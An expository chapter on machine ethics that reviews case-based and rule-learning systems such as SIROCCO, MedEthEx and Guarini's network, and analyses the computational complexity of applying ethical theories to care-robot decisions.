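Bruce McLaren, who wrote Truth-Teller, has a more practical objection. He thinks ethical problems are ill-defined, and he did not want his programs to deduce answers or make decisions. *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* gives two reasons: ethical principles are too abstract to apply easily by formal deduction, and philosophers have never agreed on which theory is best.

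His second program, SIROCCO, deals with the professional ethics of engineers. It stores past cases in a formal language, along with the principles that people used to resolve them. When a user describes a new case in that language, the program looks for similar ones and predicts which stored cases and principles are relevant. For example, an engineer might find a dangerous fault in a building whose owner had asked him to keep the report confidential. SIROCCO could retrieve earlier conflicts between confidentiality and public safety, along with the relevant parts of the professional code. The engineer would have to build an argument from them himself.

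SIROCCO found relevant cases, but it did worse than an ethics review board given the same task. The result shows that knowing a code of conduct is not enough, because recognising which part of it matters in a new case is a skill in itself. It does not show whether engineering ethics can be codified, since the formal descriptions of the cases may have left out details that the board noticed, or the program may have compared the descriptions badly.

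The Andersons reply that a problem that is ill-defined in general can still be definable in a narrow area. They add that advice that agrees with earlier decisions has some value even if nobody has settled which theory is best. They try to show with their medical program that this can work.

### The Andersons' medical program

MedEthEx deals with one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment that a health-care worker recommended. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

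Three duties bear on the choice: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for autonomy. They come from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's four principles of biomedical ethics. The program leaves out the fourth, justice. Each act receives a score for each duty, from −2 for seriously violating it to +2 for satisfying it most fully, with 0 if the duty is not involved.

- Nonmaleficence: an act scores +2 if it is likely to prevent severe harm and +1 if it is likely to prevent some harm. It scores −2 or −1 if it is likely to lead to harm that the worker could have prevented.
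- Beneficence: an act scores +2 or +1 if it is likely to improve the patient's life significantly or somewhat, and −2 or −1 if the other act would have done so.
- Autonomy: trying again always scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if the worker believes that the refusal is fully autonomous, and +1 if not. A fully autonomous refusal rests on enough understanding and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

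The treatment can therefore prevent no harm, some harm or severe harm, and bring no benefit, some benefit or a lot. The refusal can be fully autonomous or not, which makes 18 possible cases (3 × 3 × 2). The Andersons and their colleague Chris Armen gave the program the right answers to four of them. The scores below are in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

| Training case | Try again | Accept | Right act |
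|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A man refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| 2. A man refuses a medicine that would only ease some symptoms, because of false rumours about its safety | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| 3. A man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he is free of cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
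| 4. A man refuses simple surgery on a large facial growth, and his doctor believes that depression is the reason | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

The program learned from these cases by inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. It also received four wrong answers, which were the same cases with the acts swapped. It started with the rule that every act is better than every other, then added and refined conditions until the rule fitted all the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

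The result works with differences, meaning the first act's score on a duty minus the second act's. The first act is preferable if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The difference for autonomy is at least 3.
2. The difference for nonmaleficence is at least −1, for beneficence at least −3, and for autonomy at least −1.
3. The difference for nonmaleficence is at least 1, and for autonomy at least −2.
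4. The difference for beneficence is at least 3, and for autonomy at least −2.

In words, the health-care worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any preventable harm or to the loss of a great benefit.

The tired patient who refused her tablet because of a neighbour's bad advice can serve as a test. Suppose the tablet is likely to prevent a stroke but will not otherwise improve her life. Trying again scores +2, 0, −1 and accepting her refusal scores −2, 0, +1. The differences in favour of trying again are 2 − (−2) = 4, 0 − 0 = 0 and −1 − 1 = −2. The third condition holds, so trying again is preferable. With the acts swapped, the differences are −4, 0 and 2, and none of the conditions holds.

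Suppose instead that the worker decides the patient did understand her situation. Accepting the refusal then scores +2 for autonomy, so the difference in its favour is 2 − (−1) = 3. The first condition holds, and the worker should accept the refusal, even though the risk of a stroke is unchanged.

### Why weights were not enough

Anderson and colleagues say that a simpler method, giving each duty a weight and choosing the act with the higher weighted total, could not capture how the duties are related. Two of their training cases prove this. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. In case 1 the differences in favour of accepting are −4, −4 and 3, so accepting wins only if 3*a* is greater than 4*n* + 4*b*, which means *n* + *b* must be less than 0.75*a*. In case 3 the differences in favour of trying again are 2, 2 and −2, so trying again wins only if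 *n* + *b* is greater than *a*. No positive weights satisfy both requirements.

Part of this difficulty comes from the scale, which separates a fully autonomous refusal from a confused one by only one point, although the ethicists treat the difference as decisive. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +10 instead of +2, weights of 1 for autonomy, 1.1 for nonmaleficence and 0.6 for beneficence would give the right verdict in all 18 cases. The need for a logical rule therefore shows little about the nature of duties, but it does show that designers cannot treat the choice of scale as a technical detail.

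### What the program shows and assumes

MedEthEx shows that a machine can turn verdicts on a few cases into a principle that people can read, dispute and apply to cases outside the training set. This is evidence against the view that conflicts between duties never follow a pattern. It is weaker evidence that ethics in general can be put into principles.

The program's answers depended partly on how it generalised. The four training cases also fit a different principle, under which the worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and the levels of harm and benefit at stake, each from 0 to 2, add up to at least 2. The two principles disagree in only one of the 18 cases, where a confused patient faces some harm and would gain no other benefit. The worker should try again under the learned principle but accept the refusal under the alternative. The program got this case right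 because it favoured rules that restrict as few duties as possible, not because of anything in the examples.

The rule can also contradict itself outside the dilemma it came from. Suppose a patient is equally happy with either of two treatments. Treatment A would prevent some harm, and treatment B would greatly improve her life. A scores +1 for nonmaleficence and −2 for beneficence, B scores −1 and +2, and their scores for autonomy are equal. The differences in favour of A are 2, −4 and 0, so A is preferable by the third condition. The differences in favour of B are −2, 4 and 0, so B is preferable by the fourth. Anderson and colleagues could easily fix this, since they expect to refine the rule when new cases conflict with it, but the contradiction shows how closely the rule fits a dilemma with two particular options.

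The program also depends on the Andersons' assumption that ethicists agree about the cases, and the team's own ethicist helped decide the right answers. Anderson and Anderson say that if ethicists disagree about an activity, people should probably not let machines do it. Tolmeijer and colleagues object to such restrictions because people would lose the benefits of machines such as self-driving cars, which could prevent many accidents.

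With MedEthEx, as with any adviser, much of the moral judgement happens before anyone applies the principle. The program helps its user by asking questions and converting the answers into scores, but ethicists had to write the questions.

A particularist would add that the scale fixes in advance which way each reason counts. Suppose a patient with recurring depression has told her nurse, while well, "If I refuse my medicine when I am low, please keep asking." Trying again would respect her wishes, but the scale always gives it −1 for autonomy. The designers could redefine the score to allow for earlier requests, but they would then have to consider requests that she had since withdrawn or had made to please her family.

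If two cases have the same scores but ethicists recommend different acts, Anderson and Anderson conclude that either the list omits a relevant feature of one case or the scale needs more levels. The machine would prompt the ethicists to help find what is missing. The Andersons' project website, Machine Ethics, describes a method that also derives the relevant features and duties from agreed cases instead of taking them from a textbook.

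This procedure can repair the principle for any finite set of cases. But new cases might keep requiring repairs forever, as particularists expect. Researchers could test this by counting how many new features each additional hundred cases requires. If the number fell towards zero, that would be good evidence that this area of ethics can be codified. MedEthEx could not provide such evidence because it had only 18 cases, which its designers listed in advance.

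The Andersons reused the principle in a second program, EthEl, which reminds patients to take their medicine and decides when a refusal is serious enough to report to a supervisor. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how long the harm would take to develop, and the program raises the scores as the hours pass. They treat notifying the supervisor as equivalent to trying again. The two acts are similar, but notifying the supervisor also reveals the patient's refusal, and none of the three duties explicitly covers her privacy.

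### A network without stated principles

When critics asked Dancy how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles, he suggested that artificial neural networks might provide the answer. Guarini used his own network to examine this suggestion.

Guarini's network classifies cases in which one person, Jack or Jill, kills the other or allows the other to die. Each case may include some of six motives and eight consequences. The network receives the description one phrase at a time and keeps a record of what it has processed so far. Training pushes its output towards 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones, without supplying a rule such as "killing is wrong". In the later experiments, Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others.

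He was particularly interested in acts that free someone from a burden that another person has imposed by force. The idea comes from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who imagined someone waking up connected to a famous violinist who will die if she disconnects herself. In the training cases, it was permissible to let the other person die for this reason but impermissible to kill them.

Guarini then tested the two features separately. When the description was only "Jill kills Jack", the network's output was "impermissible", although it had never trained on that description alone. When he replaced the act with a meaningless filler and kept the freedom from a burden, the output was "permissible". When killing and freedom from a burden appeared together, the output was "impermissible" in all 37 cases. Yet by one statistical measure of distance, the network's internal representation of such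 a case was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones.

His explanation is that the two features push in opposite directions throughout the network, but killing has more influence at the final stage. If the network had treated killing for freedom as an indivisible whole, as an extreme holist might expect, it would be hard to explain why these cases were close to permissible ones. He therefore thinks the network contains implicit "contributory standards", which fix whether a feature counts for or against an act, but not how much. Planning usually makes a killing worse, but in a just war careful planning might make it less bad by limiting the violence, though killing would count against the act in both situations.

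This is a reasonable account of what the network does, but it is weaker evidence about morality. Guarini admits that another measure of distance might give different results. He also chose the motives and consequences and supplied the verdicts, so the network may only have recovered regularities in his judgements. A particularist could say that the cases were too simple to contain anything but regularities. Still, the experiment counts against Dancy's suggestion, because a network that learns without stated principles may acquire something like them.

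Guarini also asks whether moral principles are surveyable, a more useful question for designers than whether they exist. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* calls a standard "surveyable" if it is limited in length and complexity. A true principle about promises might have ten thousand exceptions, and then nobody could use it in an argument. A computer could store and check all the exceptions, but if it cited them to a patient, she could not judge whether they were acceptable. A principle that only a machine can survey would therefore not serve the Andersons' purpose.

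Guarini's view that revising moral beliefs requires principles fits these results. His network only classifies cases, but he suggests that a second system could extract the network's implicit standards and state them explicitly. The second system might describe those standards wrongly, and the machine could then detect a mismatch between its verdicts and its stated principles, as people sometimes do. But he has not shown that revision requires principles, since a system might also revise a verdict by comparing the case directly with others.

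### Building a code from maxims

In 2006, the philosopher Thomas Powers considered how a machine might use Kant's test to build its own moral code. The machine would take a maxim (a personal rule of action), turn it into a rule for everyone, and classify the act as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. It would also check whether each new rule contradicted those it had already accepted.

Suppose a care robot considers two maxims: "I will keep whatever patients tell me in confidence" and "I will tell the doctor whenever a patient is in serious danger." Both seem acceptable as rules for everyone. Then a patient tells the robot in confidence that she has stopped taking her heart tablets. The two rules now require opposite things. The robot will keep whichever rule it accepted first and reject the other. Two identical robots could end up with different ethics only because they considered the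 same maxims in a different order.

Powers recognised that the machine would need rules of priority for accepting maxims. The Andersons ask why it should keep the old maxims and reject the new one, other than because the old ones came first. The designers could keep whichever maxim is more important, but they would then need a way to compare trust with safety, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

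Powers also suggested that the machine should keep its background assumptions even when exceptions occasionally override them. This requires a logic in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. The robot could keep both rules as defaults but break confidentiality when someone's life is at risk. A good nurse would probably do the same, but someone has to specify which default yields to the other, just as someone has to settle conflicts between Ross's duties.

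### Proving compliance with a code

Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello leave the choice of principles to others. In 2006 they proposed that engineers write a robot's ethical code in deontic logic and have a computer prove that the robot takes only permissible actions, and that it performs all its obligatory ones except where the available actions tie or conflict. They argue that such proofs, which the system could explain in ordinary English, may be the best way to establish trust. Critics doubt that the logic is practical and that programs can reason with it efficiently.

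Their method would help a hospital that already knew what it wanted from its robots, but it doesn't help anyone choose an ethical code, because the proofs work equally well for a bad one. If the code required robots to pressure every patient who refused medicine, a computer could prove that they always did so.

In the case of the heart tablets, the robot is obliged both to keep the patient's confidence and to warn her doctor. These obligations conflict, so the hospital could not work out what the robot would do from a proof that it meets its obligations "except where they conflict". Engineers could add the Andersons' learned principle to settle conflicts about refusals, but that principle does not cover confidentiality.

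## How much computation ethical theories demand

A hospital could not use a principle that took its robot a century to apply, even if the principle covered every refusal. Computational complexity theory studies obstacles of this kind by measuring how many steps an algorithm takes and how fast that number grows as the problem gets larger.

If a robot looks after n patients, comparing every pair of them takes roughly n² steps, while considering every possible group takes roughly 2^n.

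| n | n² | 2^n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 900 | about 1.07 billion |
| 60 | 3,600 | about 1.15 × 10^18 |

At a billion steps a second, a computer would need about 36.5 years for the largest number in the table. Growth like n² is polynomial, because n is raised to a fixed power, and growth like 2^n is exponential. With exponential growth, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more patients in the same time.

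A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input. Some problems seem to be intractable. Suppose the robot has a free hour and a list of tasks, each with a length in minutes and a score for how much good it does. The robot must decide whether any set of tasks that fits within the hour scores at least 100 points. It can quickly check a proposed set by adding up the minutes and the points, but finding a set that qualifies may be much harder. Computer scientists describe this difference with the following classes.

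- P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
- A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP, as the task-list problem does.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Its hardest members, the PSPACE-complete problems, are probably harder than anything in NP.

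Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

These classes describe the worst case, the hardest inputs of each size. If every task on the robot's list takes a whole number of minutes, the robot can work out the best total for one minute, two minutes and so on up to sixty, considering one task at a time. For thirty tasks this takes about 30 × 60 = 1,800 steps, although there are more than a billion possible sets of tasks. The problem is still NP-complete because its hardest cases involve task lengths with very many digits, which a care robot would never meet.

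### Early rankings of the theories

Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, made an early attempt to rank ethical theories by how much computation they require. He defined the condition an act must satisfy under hedonism, consequentialism and deontology (ethics based on duties or rules), and analysed how long a computer would take to check each condition. Hedonism required the least computation, and the other two were equally complex. According to Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Reynolds found that both could take exponential time in the worst case. They contrast this with work by Felix Lindner, Robert Mattmüller and Bernhard Nebel, who found that deontology requires far less computation than utilitarianism.

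The two results can both be correct because each is about a problem formulated from a theory, not the theory itself. Formulating a problem means specifying a definite input and output, and different problems can require very different amounts of computation.

Stenseke therefore analyzes particular problems as a theory defines them, not how hard it is to "be moral" in general. He mostly asks for exact solutions. If he accepted approximate ones, he would have to say how far an answer may fall short of the best one, and he thinks this would vary from case to case.

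### Choosing the best plan

His simplest problems assume that prediction takes no computation. The robot has an oracle, an imaginary device that gives the moral value of any action or plan in one step. To find the best of n actions, the robot consults the oracle n times. If pleasure, fairness and trust each require a separate consultation, the total is 3n, which is still easy.

The robot needs more computation when it can combine actions. Opening a window and running a bath may each be good for a patient, but doing both may give her a chill, so the robot must evaluate combinations as well as single actions. If it may perform at most two of ten actions, there are 55 possible sets. Order can also matter, since some medicines work only after a meal. There are 100 possible sequences of one or two different actions. With the limit fixed at two, both numbers grow polynomially with the number of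 available actions.

If a robot can perform one or more of n actions, once each, there are 2^n − 1 sets of actions to consider. If the order of the actions also matters, the number of possible sequences grows even faster.

| Available actions | Sets | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10^18 |

At a billion consultations a second, the robot could compare all the sets of twenty actions in about a thousandth of a second. Comparing all the sequences would take some 210 years. Stenseke explains the same growth with a diner who has to imagine every combination of ingredients at a salad bar. He says that 60 ingredients would take 37 billion years at a billion salads a second, but that is roughly the time at one salad a second. The correct figure is about 36.5 years.

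The explosion depends on the assumption in Stenseke's problem that the value of one plan is no guide to the value of any other, which means the robot cannot safely skip any of them. The moral values of different plans are rarely so unrelated. If a plan's value were the sum of the values of its actions, the robot could choose every action with a positive value, which takes n steps.

A more realistic assumption is that actions affect each other's value in pairs, as the window and the bath do. With ten possible actions, ten numbers for the actions and 45 for the pairs would then give the value of every combination, but finding the best combination is still NP-hard in general. Regularity in what matters morally can greatly reduce the computation needed, but it doesn't always make the problem tractable.

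### Predicting what will happen

Real robots have no oracle, so a consequentialist robot has to predict the effects of its actions. A common tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the probability of the second depends on the first. Stenseke draws one for a trolley problem, with eight yes-or-no variables that include whether it is a public holiday, whether the train operators are stressed, whether a trolley has run away, and whether the trolley will hit five people.

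Suppose a robot has only the information that it is a holiday and must calculate the probability that the trolley will hit the five people. It could add up the probabilities of all the combinations in which it is a holiday and the trolley hits them. Eight yes-or-no variables have 2^8 = 256 combinations, but thirty have more than a billion.

Better methods use the shape of the network. If the variables form a chain, with each depending only on the one before it, the calculation takes about n × v² steps, where n is the number of variables and v is the number of values each can take. For thirty yes-or-no variables, that is about 120 steps. But for networks in general, calculating a probability exactly is NP-hard, and so is approximating it within a guaranteed margin.

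Stenseke reports that a polynomial-time approximation is available if the network has no conditional probabilities close to zero. This condition is less suited to ethics than to some other subjects. A drug might kill one patient in a million, and a designer who left out that possibility to speed up the calculation would remove the consequence the robot most needs to consider. Stenseke notes more generally that conditions that make prediction tractable may not hold in reality.

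Planning is even harder when the robot cannot observe everything that matters. With three decisions, each between two actions, the care robot had 128 possible plans. With ten decisions, a plan must specify 1,023 choices, so there are 2^1,023 (about 10^308) possible plans. An algorithm does not have to list them all, but finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete even when the number of decisions is fixed.

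In another of Stenseke's examples, a kindergarten manager has fewer babysitters than children. A babysitter learns the mood and activity of the child she attends to, while the unattended children may be getting into mischief. Mathematicians call this a restless bandit problem, and finding the best way to allocate the babysitters is PSPACE-hard. Determining whether the best achievable score is above zero is equally hard, which rules out any general guarantee of getting close to the best score.

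Stenseke mentions in a note that approximation guarantees become possible if the limit only has to hold on average. A hospital with five robots could use such a method if it were able to borrow a sixth on busy days and lend one out on quiet days. Sharing robots this way may therefore help its patients more than buying a faster computer.

### When other agents are choosing too

A robot's best action may also depend on what others do. Suppose two care robots meet at a narrow corridor. If both enter, they collide and each gets −10. If one enters and the other waits, the one that enters gets 2 and the one that waits gets 1. If both wait, each gets 0.

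A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every agent such that no agent can do better by changing only its own. One robot going while the other waits is an equilibrium, because the waiting robot would collide if it went and the moving robot would gain nothing by waiting. Stenseke is interested in equilibria because many moral rules, like equilibria, work well when everybody follows them.

Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, but finding one can be hard. Even with two players, the problem is among the hardest in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but may have no fast way to find it. If the equilibrium must also be morally attractive, for example by giving the players the highest possible total payoff, the problem becomes NP-hard.

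Correlated equilibria are easier to compute. Suppose a light in the corridor chooses at random which robot should go and signals the other to wait. Neither robot gains by disobeying if the other obeys, and over time each averages a payoff of 1.5. Algorithms can find a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. But for games with many players and a compact description, finding the one with the highest total benefit is NP-hard in nearly every class of these games that researchers have examined.

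Predicting other agents takes still more computation, because each may be trying to predict the rest. If a robot considers four possible models of another agent at each of four levels of "what she thinks I think", it has to solve 4^4 = 256 planning problems, each of which may be PSPACE-complete. People seem to reason through far fewer levels. Stenseke cites research that fitted a model to behaviour in many games and found an average depth of about 1.5 levels.

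He suggests designing the situation so that agents reach good results without much calculation. When two people share a cake, one can cut it and the other choose, and neither has to work out what the other is thinking. The corridor light likewise reduces how much the robots have to calculate. But such designs protect only the interests the designers considered. A light that is fair to both robots might still delay the one carrying urgent medicine.

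### Are rules cheaper than outcomes?

Many machine ethicists expect a robot that follows rules to need less computation than one that calculates consequences. Some psychological evidence supports this. In one experiment that Stenseke describes, an extra mental task slowed people's utilitarian judgements but not their other judgements. Many consequentialists also recommend following rules in daily life because nobody has the time or information to calculate every effect.

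*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) shows how much computation ethical principles demand when a robot has to check whether they permit a plan it already has.

| Principle | What the plan must satisfy | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | No action in it is bad in itself | Linear in the plan's length |
| Do no harm | It leaves no harm that skipping some of its actions would have avoided | co-NP-complete |
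| Asimov's first law | It leaves no harm that any other plan would have avoided | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarianism | No other plan leads to a better final state | PSPACE-complete |

The class co-NP is like NP, except that the quick check is for the answer "no". Here, someone could name the actions to skip to show that a plan breaks the principle, but finding those actions may take a long search. Suppose a robot turns on a radio and leaves a door open, and either action alone would wake the patient in the next bed. Skipping only one makes no difference, so the robot has to consider skipping both. A plan with twenty actions has 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations of actions to keep or skip.

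Checking Asimov's first law is as computationally hard as checking utilitarianism, although most people would call the law a rule. The principles that are hard to check are those that require a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Lindner and colleagues also examined the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harm as a side effect but not as a means to a goal. It requires that no action is bad in itself, but checking the whole doctrine is co-NP-complete because the robot must work out whether a harm served as a means.

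Deontology requires little computation in this model partly because the modellers have already made the moral judgements. The robot receives a number for every action and only has to check for negative ones. In the footbridge version of the trolley problem, where pushing a man off a bridge would stop the trolley, the modellers gave pushing a value of −1. The robot did not have to work out whether pushing people off bridges is wrong or whether this case was an exception.

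Stenseke makes a similar objection to the claim that rules simply take less computation. Applying a stored rule takes one step, but recognising the situations it covers, and knowing that it always suits them, may require an enormous amount of knowledge. A car can apply "Do not harm others" fairly easily if the rule mainly means avoiding collisions. A robot in a classroom could hurt a child's feelings in more ways than its designers could list.

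People find many laws easy to follow, but they rely on judges and lawyers to interpret difficult cases. A robot that had to interpret those cases itself would lose much of the computational advantage of following laws.

The amount of computation the Golden Rule requires depends on whose preferences the robot considers. If it treats others according to its own preferences, it has to check n actions against p preferences, or make n × p checks in total. This takes little computation, but a judge who disliked prison and followed the same rule could never sentence anyone to it. If the robot instead considers everyone's preferences, Stenseke counts 80 billion checks for two actions, five preferences per person and eight billion people. A computer that performed a billion checks a second would finish in 80 seconds, but finding out everyone's preferences would take much longer.

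If a robot has to justify its actions by logic, the language of its rules also affects how much computation it needs. In modal logic, checking whether a statement holds in one given model takes time proportional to the size of the problem. Checking whether it holds in every possible model is PSPACE-complete for several standard systems. If the language can also express common knowledge (everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on), this second check is known to require exponential time in the worst case. A robot could therefore quickly check that its rules permit an action on today's ward, but proving that they would permit it on any ward could take a very long time.

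### Saving a calculation as a rule

Stenseke and Balkenius compared three simple programs in a simulation with ten situations, each with several possible actions. Every action had a value between −40 and +40, which the programs could learn only by trying the action.

- The first program tried every action in a situation, then compared all the values each time it returned.
- The second chose the first action it found with a positive value.
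- The third began like the first, but once it had found the best action it stored a rule to choose that action in future.

Over 300 decisions, the second program was much faster than the first but produced worse results. The third matched the first's results with a twentieth of the computation.

The experiment shows how rules can preserve the benefit of an earlier calculation, which is the usual argument for rule utilitarianism. The experiment is weaker evidence about deontology, because the stored rules were right only when judged by their consequences. The environment also suited the rules, since the same situations kept recurring and the values never changed. If a patient developed an allergy, the third program would keep giving her the medicine that had once been best, unless someone told it to recalculate.

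The count of steps did not include learning the rules. A program that learns by trying every action will sometimes perform one worth −40. Stenseke and Balkenius recommend this strategy only where no action leads to a devastating result. A hospital would want its robot to learn from records or simulations instead, and how many examples a machine needs to learn is a separate problem.

### Breadth against depth

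A robot with limited time must also choose what to think about. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, in *Bounded Morality*, distinguish the breadth of moral reasoning from its depth. Breadth is the number of people or other entities that an agent represents separately, plus the number of direct influences between them. Depth is how many steps into the future the agent looks. They propose a simple model of cost:

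cost = α × b + β × b × H^p

Here b is breadth, H is depth, and α, β and p are fixed numbers. If all three are 1 and the robot's budget is 120, it can look 19 steps ahead with a breadth of 6, but only 5 with a breadth of 20 and 1 with a breadth of 60.

Their main example is a social network with two extremists, two moderates and a person who connects them. A moderator can punish only the extremists, or punish the connector as well. Looking 2 steps ahead, the moderator scores these options at −0.297 and −0.088, so punishing all three looks better. Looking 10 steps ahead, when resentment has had time to spread, the scores are −0.581 and −0.715, so punishing only the extremists looks better. It is also the better option over an unlimited future.

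Too little breadth can cause the same mistake. If the moderator groups the connector with the extremists, it has to treat all three alike, so it cannot choose the better option, however far ahead it looks.

Kanwal and colleagues use the framework to interpret ethical theories as ways of allocating limited computation. Act utilitarians consider many people at moderate depth. Contractualists, who ask whether each person could reasonably object, consider a few people in great depth. Virtuous agents act from learned habits and don't look ahead at all. Kanwal and colleagues admit these descriptions are caricatures.

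Their measure of success favours one kind of ethical theory, although they say their framework favours none. They define the ideal choice as the one with the greatest total welfare over time, with later welfare counting for less, and treat ethical theories as approximations to that choice. A Kantian who refuses to deceive a patient is not trying to approximate it. She would still refuse even with unlimited time and a perfect prediction of the results. The framework can explain why people who share a goal disagree when they divide their attention differently, but it leaves out disagreements about the goal.

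The formula also underestimates the computation that planning can require, because it includes following events into the future but leaves out the worst case for searching through possible plans. That search is why comparing all the sequences of twenty actions would take 210 years, so a real robot might have to give up more breadth or depth than the formula suggests.

### Could a machine be morally perfect?

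Stenseke's conclusion that "perfect moral machines are impossible" rests partly on these results. If a problem is NP-hard, and P and NP differ, any program that always answers in polynomial time must sometimes be wrong. As with the halting problem, people probably face the same limit.

The claim concerns programs that must solve every case, however large. A program can fail on some enormous problem and still handle everything that happens on a particular ward. If it chooses among four actions at each of three steps, it can easily compare all 64 sequences. Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false makes a logical formula true, was the first problem proved to be NP-complete. Yet the programs engineers use regularly solve cases with many thousands of variables, because practical cases often have structure that the hardest ones lack. Stenseke accepts that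 intractable problems can have useful solutions, and points out that a logic whose worst cases take exponential time still helps engineers verify programs.

Hospitals can also accept an approximation of the best act. Stenseke objects that an approximation may be arbitrarily bad. If the best act is worth 100, the best available approximation might be worth only 50. Whether that matters depends on what is lost. A robot that chooses a slightly less pleasant film for a patient has done nothing wrong, but a robot that saves only one of two patients when it could have saved both has failed badly.

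Many moral theories forbid some acts and leave people free to choose among the rest, rather than requiring the best act. Stenseke considers this reply but thinks designers would still have to justify where they draw the line between permissible and impermissible acts. They would, but that is a moral problem and need not involve a long search. If the rule is never to force medicine on a competent patient, the robot can always follow it by waiting, even if it never finds the best way to persuade her.

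Less computing power can sometimes improve behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If they know they will play exactly 100 rounds, each has a reason to defect in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. Knowing this, each also has a reason to defect in the 99th round, and so on back to the first. Players who follow this reasoning all the way back end up with 100 points each, although cooperating throughout would have given them 300 each.

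In 1985 Abraham Neyman modelled the players of a prisoner's dilemma, repeated for a known number of rounds, as simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. Stenseke reports that cooperating in every round is an equilibrium if each machine has at least two states but fewer states than there are rounds. The machines cannot count to the final round, so they play as if the game had no end. A player with enough memory to count the rounds could break the cooperation by defecting in the last one.

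This is an exception to the idea that more computation makes agents more moral, but it depends on the players pursuing their own interests. Designers can build a robot to cooperate without weakening its memory. Cooperation can also harm other people. If two shops use pricing programs that can't count to the last round, the programs might cooperate to keep prices high, and customers would pay more.

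### If nobody can follow a theory, is it false?

Stenseke asks what purpose moral theorising serves if it cannot inform decisions. One argument against an intractable theory rests on the principle that "ought" implies "can". On this argument, a robot that cannot work out the best plan has no obligation to carry it out.

The word "can" is ambiguous because a robot may be able to perform every action in the best plan without being able to identify the plan. In the same way, someone at a locked safe can turn the dial to the right numbers without knowing what they are. A utilitarian can therefore keep utilitarianism as a standard for judging acts, as Bentham and Mill did, but the robot still needs some other procedure for choosing them.

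A standard can help people choose that procedure even if they never find the best act. Kanwal and colleagues define an agent's regret as the value of the best possible course of action minus the value of the course it takes. Suppose the best course is worth an unknown amount V, and two procedures lead to courses worth 70 and 60. Their regrets are V − 70 and V − 60, so the first is better by 10 whatever V is. A hospital could therefore compare two robots without knowing what a perfect one would do, as long as it could measure the results of both. The comparison would not show whether the better robot was good enough.

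Stenseke extends his analysis to people with what he calls the Moral Tractability Thesis. It draws on the idea that human thinking may be limited to tractable computations. If moral thinking is limited in this way, complexity restricts which problems a theory's followers can reasonably be expected to solve.

This is a useful guide to psychology, but the size of the problem matters. People probably don't regularly find the best of all the sequences of twenty actions, but they might well compare every combination of four. The boundary between polynomial and exponential growth is a poor measure of what a brain can do. An algorithm that takes n^100 steps is polynomial, yet it takes more than 10^30 steps when n = 2, while an exponential algorithm that takes 2^n steps needs only 16 when n = 4. Stenseke himself warns against treating the boundary as a definitive line between feasible and infeasible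 problems.

In ethics, the thesis supports conclusions about blame more directly than about right and wrong. If a nurse has ten seconds to decide and the best choice would take a year to find, it would be unfair to blame her for missing it. Her choice would still not be the best one, and a colleague with more time might later find a better one for the next patient.

Intractability is a more serious objection to a theory that makes the reasoning itself a duty. Suppose a theory holds that an agent acts rightly only if she has first checked that everyone affected could accept her principle. If she cannot complete the check, she cannot satisfy the theory even by luck, whereas a utilitarian might happen to choose the best act. Defenders would have to require less, for example that she consider the objections she could reasonably foresee, which would change what the theory says is right as well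 as how people should apply it.

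## Whether moral judgement can be learned from human data

In *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?*, Rzepka and Araki (2005) proposed that machines should learn ethics much as people do, from examples and from other people's reactions. Most nurses, for example, learn this way how to treat a patient who refuses her medicine, and few could state the principle they follow. Rzepka and Araki compared morality to language, because most people behave ethically without having studied ethics, just as they speak without having studied grammar. They suggested that machines "imitating millions not few" might be safer than machines that obey general rules chosen by a few people.

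Their program searched Japanese web pages for what people usually do in a situation and how they feel about it. To measure whether people like something, it counted how often they wrote that they liked, loved, disliked or hated it, giving love and hate 1.3 times the weight. Suppose pages about being woken at night contain 20 uses of "liked", 10 of "loved", 40 of "disliked" and 20 of "hated". The favourable total is 20 + (10 × 1.3) = 33 and the unfavourable total is 40 + (20 × 1.3) = 66, so by this measure a care robot should let its patient sleep.

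Rzepka and Araki thought the amount of ordinary experience on the web might keep a robot safe. They found about 41 times as much about what to do after cutting a finger as about what to do when one rules the world, so a program could ignore ideas that few people write about. But some rare situations are very important for a robot to handle well, such as a patient's unusual reaction to a common drug.

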